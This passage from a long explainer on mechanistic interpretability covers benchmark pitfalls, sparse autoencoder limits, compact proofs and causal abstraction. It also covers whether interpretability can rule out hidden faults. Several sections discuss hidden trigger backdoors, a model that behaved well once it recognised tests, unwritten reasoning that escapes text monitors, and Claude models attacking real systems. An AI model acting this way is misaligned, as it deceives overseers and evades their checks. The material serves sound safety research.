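Khan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests how well methods describe a model's parts rather than how well they locate them. In ten small models with known circuits, Geng and colleagues found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than the true one while reproducing less of the model's behaviour. This also casts some doubt on *MIB*'s rankings, since its main measures are built from faithfulness.

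### A checklist

- **Run the whole method on random networks.** If they give equally good explanations, the result says little about what the model learned.
- **Check a feature on paraphrases.** A feature labelled "violent act" may respond only to the word "kill".
- **Remove the named parts from the full model, then search again.** Backups and counterweights can hide how much a part matters.
- **Use at least two kinds of ablation.** If they favour different circuits, the score can't decide between them.
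- **Patch the pieces of a direction separately.** If only the combination works, it may be acting through a dormant pathway.
- **Look for a rival explanation.** Use another method or random seed, and if both results pass, find an intervention on which they disagree.
- **Test new wordings, and report how much the result varies.** A circuit that works on one version of a task often fails on another.

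## Can it show that a model has no hidden fault?

The checks described so far test explanations of what the model has already done. But a developer about to release a model worries that it has a fault nobody has seen. For example, it might write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a hidden fault, even if the developer understands little about the rest of the network. To rule the fault out, the developer has to show that no input would produce it, and an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. In their work on unlearning, Shone and Dunlap found hazardous knowledge in models that developers had trained to forget it, which showed that the training had failed. If they had found none, the models could still have held the knowledge in a form their method missed.

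### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose the fault appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean tests, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Even after a million clean tests, the rate could be as high as about three failures per million prompts. A hypothetical service that answers 100 million prompts a day could then have up to about 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean tests.

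The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Someone who plants a trigger phrase will choose one that ordinary prompts don't contain, and testers can't try every phrase. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{25}$ phrases of five tokens. Testers can also miss an accidental fault if their tests don't include the prompts that trigger it. Anthropic missed one this way when its pre-release audits left out the kind of cybersecurity exercise in which Claude models later attacked real systems. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that often suspect they are being tested.

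In principle, a developer could get around this by studying the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. If they knew what every part of the model did on every possible input, and how the parts combined, they could work out whether any input leads to insecure code without finding that input, but nobody knows this much about a language model.

### What a dictionary leaves out

One reason is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations only approximately. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million features.

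Published scores looked much better because researchers often reported the "loss recovered":

$$1-\frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}}-L}{L_0-L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is its loss with the SAE inserted, and $L_0$ is its loss with the activations at that point set to zero. One reply in the thread gave an example with $L=2$, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}=3$ and $L_0=13$. The score is then $1-1/11$, or 91%, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 3 undoes a great deal of training. The interpretability researchers Leo Gao and Neel Nanda broadly agreed with Bushnaq. Nanda added that the comparison with training compute is hard to make precisely, and that an SAE can still be useful for particular tasks.

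More recent figures suggest that bigger dictionaries won't remove the error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, published in April 2025, measured how much of the variation in one layer of a Gemma model with nine billion weights SAEs of different sizes left unexplained. For an SAE with $W$ features, the unexplained share was roughly

$$0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million lowers the share from 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below about 19%. Larger SAEs also failed mostly on the same passages as smaller ones, so a developer can't count on a larger SAE to fix a particular failure. But a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, so better methods may capture some of it.

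A dictionary can also miss features entirely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total. The missing ones are probably the rare ones, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data. In the extreme case, if a secret trigger phrase never occurs in the text used to train the SAE, nothing in training leads the SAE to learn a feature for it.

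Neurons avoid this problem because they can all be listed, but some still lack a good description. Cammarata couldn't yet explain 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. If that share is typical, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 18,000 to 37,000 unexplained poles, which is more than enough to hide a backdoor.

A developer might try to remove the unexplained part of a model. In the discussion under Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, without having to show that the rest was harmless. The idea is good in principle, but another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Bushnaq's estimate also suggests that the stripped-down model would be much less capable. And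 a fault could survive in the part that people think they understand, for example in a feature whose label is slightly wrong.

### Parts that behave differently on new inputs

Even a complete list of a model's parts can't rule out a hidden fault if the descriptions of those parts hold only for familiar inputs. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that its weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues more recently found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations barely raised a model's loss. The two results may be compatible, because Tigges and colleagues ranked the neurons in a layer against one another on each token, so an activation they kept could still be weak for that neuron. Their loss figure is also an average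 over ordinary text, so it can't reveal what a neuron does on one prompt in a million.

Some researchers have started to prove that a component's behaviour holds over a whole range of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled as detecting repeated words. They allowed every number in the input vectors to change by up to 0.0005 and tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for the first head but on only one for the second. There were already signs of this difference under ordinary inspection, where the second head behaved as labelled on only 36 of the unaltered prompts.

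These guarantees cover only very small changes. The method could no longer certify either head when the allowed change was 0.002, which by the team's calibration is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Such a proof therefore doesn't cover changing a single word of the prompt, let alone adding a trigger phrase. Related work has similar limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model across a region of inputs, but tests them on vision models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves that a circuit matches a simple description or returns an input where it doesn't. The proof covers only a set of inputs declared in advance, and verifying whole language models isn't a goal of the work.

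### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs set the strictest standard for an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, convert an explanation into a program $C$ that examines a network's weights and returns a number. They prove that, for every network $M$ of the same design,

$$C(M)\le \mathrm{accuracy}(M)$$

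Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program has to assume the worst case. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. A good explanation lets the program guarantee high accuracy without running the network on every input. Developers can judge an explanation by how high the guaranteed accuracy is and how little computation the proof needs.

The team trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all. In the trained networks, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to.

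| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs that could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 13,000 |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 787,000 |
| Pairs of numbers, assuming the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the worst case | 2 million | 34.9% | 10.9 million |

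(These figures are averages over the 151 networks, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two.)

The second proof relies on the team's result that a network this simple is right on a full sequence if it is right on every input made from the largest number, the last number and one other number in that sequence. The third proof uses more of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of computation, but the third uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary, which doubles the guarantee.

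The last column matters most for hidden faults. Checking every input shows that the networks get about 13,000 inputs wrong, but the second proof can't exclude as many as 787,000 errors, or 4.7% of inputs. By the $3/n$ rule, 64 random tests with no errors would put the error rate below the same 4.7% with 95% confidence. The proof makes that bound certain, but a guarantee about average accuracy can't rule out a rare trigger unless it is extremely close to 100%.

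*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of small networks that had learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had given different explanations of how the networks did this, and neither led to a useful guarantee. Proofs based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. This is a good way to choose between rival explanations, although for more than half of the networks the proofs could not guarantee 95% accuracy.

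#### Why the proofs don't scale

Most of the difficulty comes from small errors that the program can't explain. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how these errors grow. It outlines a way to build compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, an SAE that covers many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell\le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell$$

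where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error it adds. Suppose each layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own. After 32 layers, the limit is $0.01\times(2^{32}-1)$, or about 43 million, which says nothing useful about the model. In a real network, the errors would probably cancel to a large extent, but the proof can't assume this without a reason.

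Gross and colleagues ran into the problem even in their one-layer networks. They approximated several matrices separately, each with a small error, and the worst-case error they calculated for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, better interpretability alone won't fix this, and researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

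The crosscoder work has made some progress on a small story-writing model with 33 million weights. Training the crosscoder to rely on one main feature per neuron increased how much those features alone preserved, from 10% to 63% of what the full crosscoder preserved. The method gives useful limits within single MLP layers, but not for a whole model.

Ruling out deception is also difficult because a proof needs an exact definition of success. That definition is easy to write for a task like returning the largest number, but nobody has a formula for determining whether an answer is deceptive.

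### How much is a clean scan worth?

Without a proof, a clean result can still make a fault less likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a serious hidden fault, and uses a scan that misses such faults a fraction $m$ of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the probability is

$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 20% and the scan catches 60% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 9%. If the scan catches 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. But nobody knows $m$ for undiscovered faults. Researchers can measure it only on faults they planted, which may be unusually easy to find.

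In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on getting there within five to ten years. Even if Anthropic meets the 2027 goal, its methods could still miss some problems, so they would not show that a model has none.

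The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic was close to the 2027 goal. Interpretability tools gave only weak and inconclusive hints about what Claude Mythos 5 believed during the cybersecurity incidents, and by then the investigators already knew what it had done. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that the interpretability team had moved towards more immediate safety work. This change in research priorities doesn't show what happened to the 2027 goal, since a team could detect many problems without understanding a whole model.

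Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2025 post that neither interpretability nor black-box testing would give highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he meant about a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, and models seem to contain many messy rules that no one has sorted out. A capable model might also learn to make its internal workings harder to read. He wasn't certain, and thought large numbers of AI researchers might change his conclusion. He also guessed that deception would be in the more orderly, readable part of a model, which would make it easier to find.

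He concluded that developers should use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that even a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive AI would be very helpful. The formula above supports his conclusion. A second scan that also catches 60% of faults would lower the probability from 9% to about 4% if its misses were independent of the first scan's, but it would add nothing if it missed the same faults. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction that his team had made by December, from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on specific safety problems.

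Cammarata's October 2026 essay reopened the argument by claiming that most neurons are readable. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

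Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may both be fair, because they count different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles with one main job. Hilton may be using a much stricter standard, since his organisation funded the original work on compact proofs. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to process a single token. A developer might look up what each one does and still not know whether some combination of them would make the model write insecure code.

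## When does a coarser explanation serve better?

Nobody can read a description of every neuron that helps process a token, so any explanation of a large model has to omit most neurons or describe them in groups. Leaving out this detail often does no harm. The explanation that a calculator adds two numbers leaves out every transistor, but it is true and lets a user predict the answers. A coarse explanation of a language model can be just as good for some purposes, if it is true of the network and detailed enough for the task.

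### Three levels for one behaviour

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same bill whatever order they unpack their items in, so the register has to follow the rules of arithmetic, and anyone can work this out without opening it. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

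For the refused sentiment request, the three levels might give these answers:

| Level | Possible explanation of the refusal | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Training rewarded the model for refusing requests worded like dangerous ones | Training data, behavioural tests |
| Algorithmic | The model checks for violent wording and gives too little weight to the task | Patterns of errors, controlled changes to prompts |
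| Implementation | Late attention heads carry "kill" to the last position, where neurons raise the score of "Sorry" | Activation patching |

All three could be true at once.

An explanation at the computational level can predict a fault before anyone looks inside the model. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, so a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 test of this prediction on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is long out of date and newer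 models may well count better, but the researchers predicted its weakness from the training objective alone, without finding a counting circuit.

A model's behaviour can also reveal something about its algorithm. Models that handle images easily find an object that differs from all the others in one obvious way. They do worse when only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, sets the object apart, and worse still as the number of other objects grows. They also sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once, so Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel and reuse the same representations of colour and shape for all of them. This is plausible, but other algorithms could produce the same errors, and a developer can't learn from the errors which part of the network to change.

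Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that controlled experiments with prompts deserve the same standing as work on a model's internals. In their view, prompting is strongest at the computational level, mechanistic work is strongest at the implementation level, and the two meet at the algorithmic level. Cipher tests show that prompts alone can produce useful findings about a model's algorithm. Models could handle ciphers that shift each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, which are common online, but did much worse with other shifts. They had probably learned particular ciphers from their training text instead of a general rule for shifting letters. However, researchers who looked inside small networks that perform modular addition found that different networks had learned different methods, which correct sums alone could not have shown.

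The levels are harder to separate in practice than in the table. An engineer can run one algorithm on many kinds of hardware, but training gives a network its algorithm and its parts together, in the same weights. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. For example, a direction in activation space can be described as a representation at the algorithmic level or as a pattern of neurons at the implementation level.

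### Testing a coarse account against the network

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a coarse account is true of a network. Suppose a network always correctly adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone proposes that it first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. Its correct answers don't show that this is true, because adding the numbers in any order gives the same sum.

The researcher therefore guesses which activations hold $a+b$ and tests the guess with two inputs. The base input is $(1,2,3)$, which normally gives 6, and the source input is $(4,5,6)$. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves the activations that supposedly hold $a+b$, and inserts them while the network processes the base. If the guess is right, this replaces $1+2=3$ with $4+5=9$. The network then adds the base's third number and outputs $9+3=12$.

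This is a stricter form of activation patching, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact output. An output of 6 would suggest that the swapped activations did not contribute to the sum, and 15 would suggest that they encoded the source's whole answer.

Even an output of 12 proves less than it seems to. A network that began with $b+c$ would give $1+11=12$ after the corresponding swap, and one that began with $a+c$ would give $10+2=12$. The three hypotheses agree because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With $(7,5,10)$ as the source, they predict 15, 16 and 19. So researchers try many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction holds:

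$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of swaps that give the predicted output}}{\text{number of swaps tried}}$$

This score is called interchange intervention accuracy. Strictly, the coarse account is an abstraction of the network only if every swap gives the predicted output. Researchers usually accept a lower score, so it matters which swaps failed. If 90 out of 100 swaps succeed and all ten failures involve negative numbers, the network probably handles negative numbers differently, and the account is still good for positive ones.

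A perfect score doesn't show how the network computes $a+b$. The network might look up the sum in something like a table, or it might combine waves, as the modular-addition network did. The coarse account would be true in both cases because it describes only what a group of parts computes. A developer could use the same test on the refusal. They might propose that the model represents "violent wording" separately from "the task the user wants done", and that only the wording determines whether it refuses. Swapping in the wording variable from a prompt about love should then produce an answer, while swapping in the task variable from a translation request should leave the refusal in place. If both predictions held for many pairs of prompts, the developer would know what kind of mistake to correct without describing individual neurons.

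### When the mapping does the work

The weak point of the test is the guess about where the network holds each variable. In the simplest case, the researcher picks certain neurons. But $a+b$ may lie along directions that involve many neurons, so a popular method called distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns a rotation $R$ of the activation vector. It then swaps the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated vector and rotates the result back:

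$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}(R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1\ldots k}\\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1\ldots n}\end{bmatrix}$$

Training adjusts $R$ to make the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. The dispute over dormant pathways was also about DAS. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defended the method partly by arguing that the critics had defined an illusion so broadly that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as one.

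Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A rotation only describes the same vector along new axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be so simple. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm if researchers allow any mapping at all.

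In the three-number example, suppose the network's activations differ for every input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can compute $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the activations and add $a$ and $b$ itself, and the sum then counts as a variable found in the network. After the swap, the mapping can convert $a+b=9$ and $c=3$ into the activations that the network would have for $(4,5,3)$, so the network outputs 12. A mapping could do equally well for $b+c$, whatever order the network really uses, because the mapping itself does the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

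Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Using powerful mappings, they got a perfect score on the "Mary and John" name task from language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Allowing only rotations or other linear mappings prevents much of this, but it assumes that networks store the relevant variables along straight directions, which is something researchers want to find out. It is also unclear how to choose between a simple mapping that scores 0.8 and a complicated one that scores 1. As with SAEs and probes, the obvious precaution is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

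### A simple probe against a dictionary of features

A coarse explanation can be true but too vague to use, so developers also need to compare the tools on the same task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. They had worked extensively on SAEs and expected them to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any accidental pattern in its training data, and they thought a classifier built from a few readable SAE features would be more likely to rely on the relevant concepts.

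They trained both kinds of classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts used jailbreaks. Some of the harmless ones contained dangerous text but only asked the model to count the words in it, which makes them similar to the refused sentiment request. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

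The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A classifier with about 20 SAE features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the SAE was supposed to have an advantage.

One reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced that loss only to 0.039. Another possibility is that "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a much better SAE might not help. Smith and colleagues suspect several causes and can't tell how much each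 contributes.

The probe is the coarser explanation because it gives a single direction and doesn't show whether the model associates harm with violence, illegal goods or the style of a jailbreak. Someone who only wants to flag dangerous requests doesn't need that detail. They also don't need to answer the usual objection that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects, because flagging only requires the information to be present.

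Readable features did help the team prepare the data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. But SAEs may not be necessary for this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. According to Smith and colleagues, the same study found that SAE-based probes rarely outperformed other methods, and did so mostly when many of the training labels were wrong.

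Goodfire objects that evaluations like these mostly use good labels and test prompts similar to the training prompts, which may understate how useful SAEs are in real products. Google DeepMind built its test around unfamiliar prompts, so the objection about prompts doesn't apply to it. The objection about labels is stronger, because Kantamneni and colleagues saw SAEs win when labels were messy. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs promising for investigating mysterious failures, when a developer doesn't yet know what to label.

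### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's broader move towards specific safety problems. Nanda and his colleagues would now measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to that goal.

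The researchers criticized their own work from 2024, when they had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation, even though nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would let anyone do. They concluded that they had learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They still thought full reverse-engineering was far out of reach, but they did not argue that others should stop trying.

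Their main example came from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. That figure is rough, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness and steering can disturb a model in other ways, but it was much more informative than the original result of zero.

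This case counts against one of Holtzman and Tan's arguments for prompting, that language models are easier to study than people because observing them doesn't change how they behave. Observation evidently did change Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. The remedy had to use the model's internals, but a coarse remedy was enough. The team needed a direction that represented awareness of being tested, not the circuit that produced that awareness.

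Nanda and colleagues say that their new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter much to them. Others thought they had given up too much. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that researchers are still making progress towards simple and faithful circuits, and cites the sparse models described earlier as one example. He also thinks mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It credits the pragmatic side with tying research to actual behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

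In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader doubted that anyone could have recognised the value of Newton's or Darwin's work by asking in advance what it would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A developer releasing a model this month has to use what works today, so for them the argument mostly concerns which tools will exist in a few years.

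### When a model explains its own arithmetic

The easiest way to get a coarse explanation is to ask the model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of the same calculation.

The graph showed two parallel routes. In one, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Haiku's answer. When the researchers asked how it got 95, Haiku's reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

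A user who read only this description would think the model had explained itself perfectly, because the answer is right and the method is valid. But the graph shows a different method. Haiku's training text contained many explanations of how to carry a digit and none of how a transformer adds in a single pass, so it could learn to describe one method while using another.

The difference could matter to a developer because the two methods should fail in different ways. A model that failed to carry the 1 would answer 85. A model that combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit could be off by ten in either direction, most likely when the estimate fell about halfway between two candidates. If the estimate for this sum had been 100, for example, 95 and 105 would have been equally close. Causal abstraction can also test for a variable like the carried digit. In the test described earlier,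 Mueller and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 and Llama and found no good evidence of it.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more likely to be the real explanation, because the model's earlier words are part of its input as it continues. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used the written digit in its calculation. A developer can test this by changing that digit and checking whether the final answer changes.

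A model can write a step that its answer depends on and still do other computation internally that it never writes down. The written reasoning may therefore be an incomplete explanation even when the answer depends on every step.

### Should researchers start from the top?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) say they think most of the field was wrong to start with the low-level parts of neural networks. They compare these networks to the weather and the mind. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that in systems with so many interacting parts, the important patterns appear only at a higher level.

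Another argument concerns size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough, something far smaller should be able to replace the model. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases for which no simple rule works, so a short explanation will tend to omit those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

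Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to a different set of texts. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing part of how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on this work "roughly nonexistent". They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. In its favour, they point out that models often keep much the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts explain less than the organisation between them.

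The argument about size applies to attempts to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but it is weaker against explanations of one behaviour, which can be short and still accurate, like the quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's sparse model. The point about unusual cases counts at least as much against top-down explanations, because a single direction for "honesty" leaves out even more than a circuit does. One standard way to find such a direction in representation engineering is to take the difference between average activations. In *AxBench*, steering with this difference did much worse than prompting, which is a simpler method.

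In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics in general that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts adds that the greater difficulty hasn't deterred biologists. This is only partly convincing, because people designed the training process but not the solution it found, and biologists rely heavily on coarse accounts of cells and organs. Potts is more persuasive in arguing that interpretability research is useful, citing cases in which studying a model's internals led to better designs. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

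On safety, though, Potts concedes much of the sceptics' case. The gains up to August 2025 seemed to have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering that year, people noticed the change in its behaviour. OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem with further training and a new system prompt. As far as is publicly known, this did not require circuit analysis. Potts would base a personal assessment of a model's risk mainly on a massive amount of adversarial testing, and would treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 tests had begun to fail in this way within a few months.

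The forum thread *SAE vs. RepE* asks why researchers should have to choose between the two approaches, and its author finds the results from SAE features encouraging, including those in the Dallas example. But one reply points out a detail of that experiment that supports the sceptics. To make the model treat Dallas as if it were in China, Lindsey and colleagues multiplied the "China" features by 8 and the "Texas" features by −2. If the "Texas" features had cleanly contained the idea of Texas, setting them to zero should have been enough. The neat groups of features in a published diagram can therefore be coarser than they appear and only approximately true.

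### Anthropic's priorities at the end of 2026

Lindsey's December 2026 update also reports new research that characterises what a model is doing at several levels of abstraction. Natural language autoencoders are one coarser method that still looks inside the model. They describe an activation in prose without naming the parts that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions became more informative as training went on and could reveal what a model had inferred about a user, such as their occupation.

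One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, because models can reason more without writing it down as they improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Haiku's sum was a harmless example of unwritten reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text would miss a plan that a model worked out entirely in its activations.

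This makes white-box monitoring more urgent, but it doesn't make it reliable. Lindsey lists improving and evaluating these methods alongside deploying them, so much of the basic work remains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers understand their effectiveness and limits poorly, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

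Monitoring favours coarse methods because a monitor may have to check every token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, roughly one two-millionth of what the model needs. An attribution graph can take a person an hour or two to interpret, so it can't be used to monitor ordinary traffic. Investigators who want to know why a model attacked a real company can spend that time, and Lindsey expects such investigations to need more interpretability work. Investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation drove the decision. Rerunning the model with edited text can sometimes answer the second question without any white-box method.

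A probe for hidden misalignment, however, probably won't work as well as Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests. Google DeepMind trained that probe on thousands of prompts that people could label by reading them. Nobody has thousands of confirmed cases in which a capable model concealed its intentions, and cases that researchers plant for training may not resemble real ones. Prose descriptions of activations don't need such labels, but they gave only weak hints in the Mythos 5 investigation.

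## What can people without technical training learn from it?

A developer who has traced a wrong refusal to a few attention heads knows which parts to change. The user who asked for the sentiment label can't change them, and mostly wants to know whether to reword the request and when to trust the model. An auditor wants evidence that someone else can check. A person whose bank used a model to reject their loan application wants to know why, and what would have changed the outcome.

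Some of these people, such as the loan applicant, need to know very little about a network. Suppose the model would have approved the application if the applicant had earned €3,000 more (an invented figure). The bank can find this out by changing the income and rerunning the model, and the applicant can act on it. A circuit showing how the network processes income would be a much more detailed explanation, but the applicant couldn't do anything with it.

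### Who asks to see inside a model?

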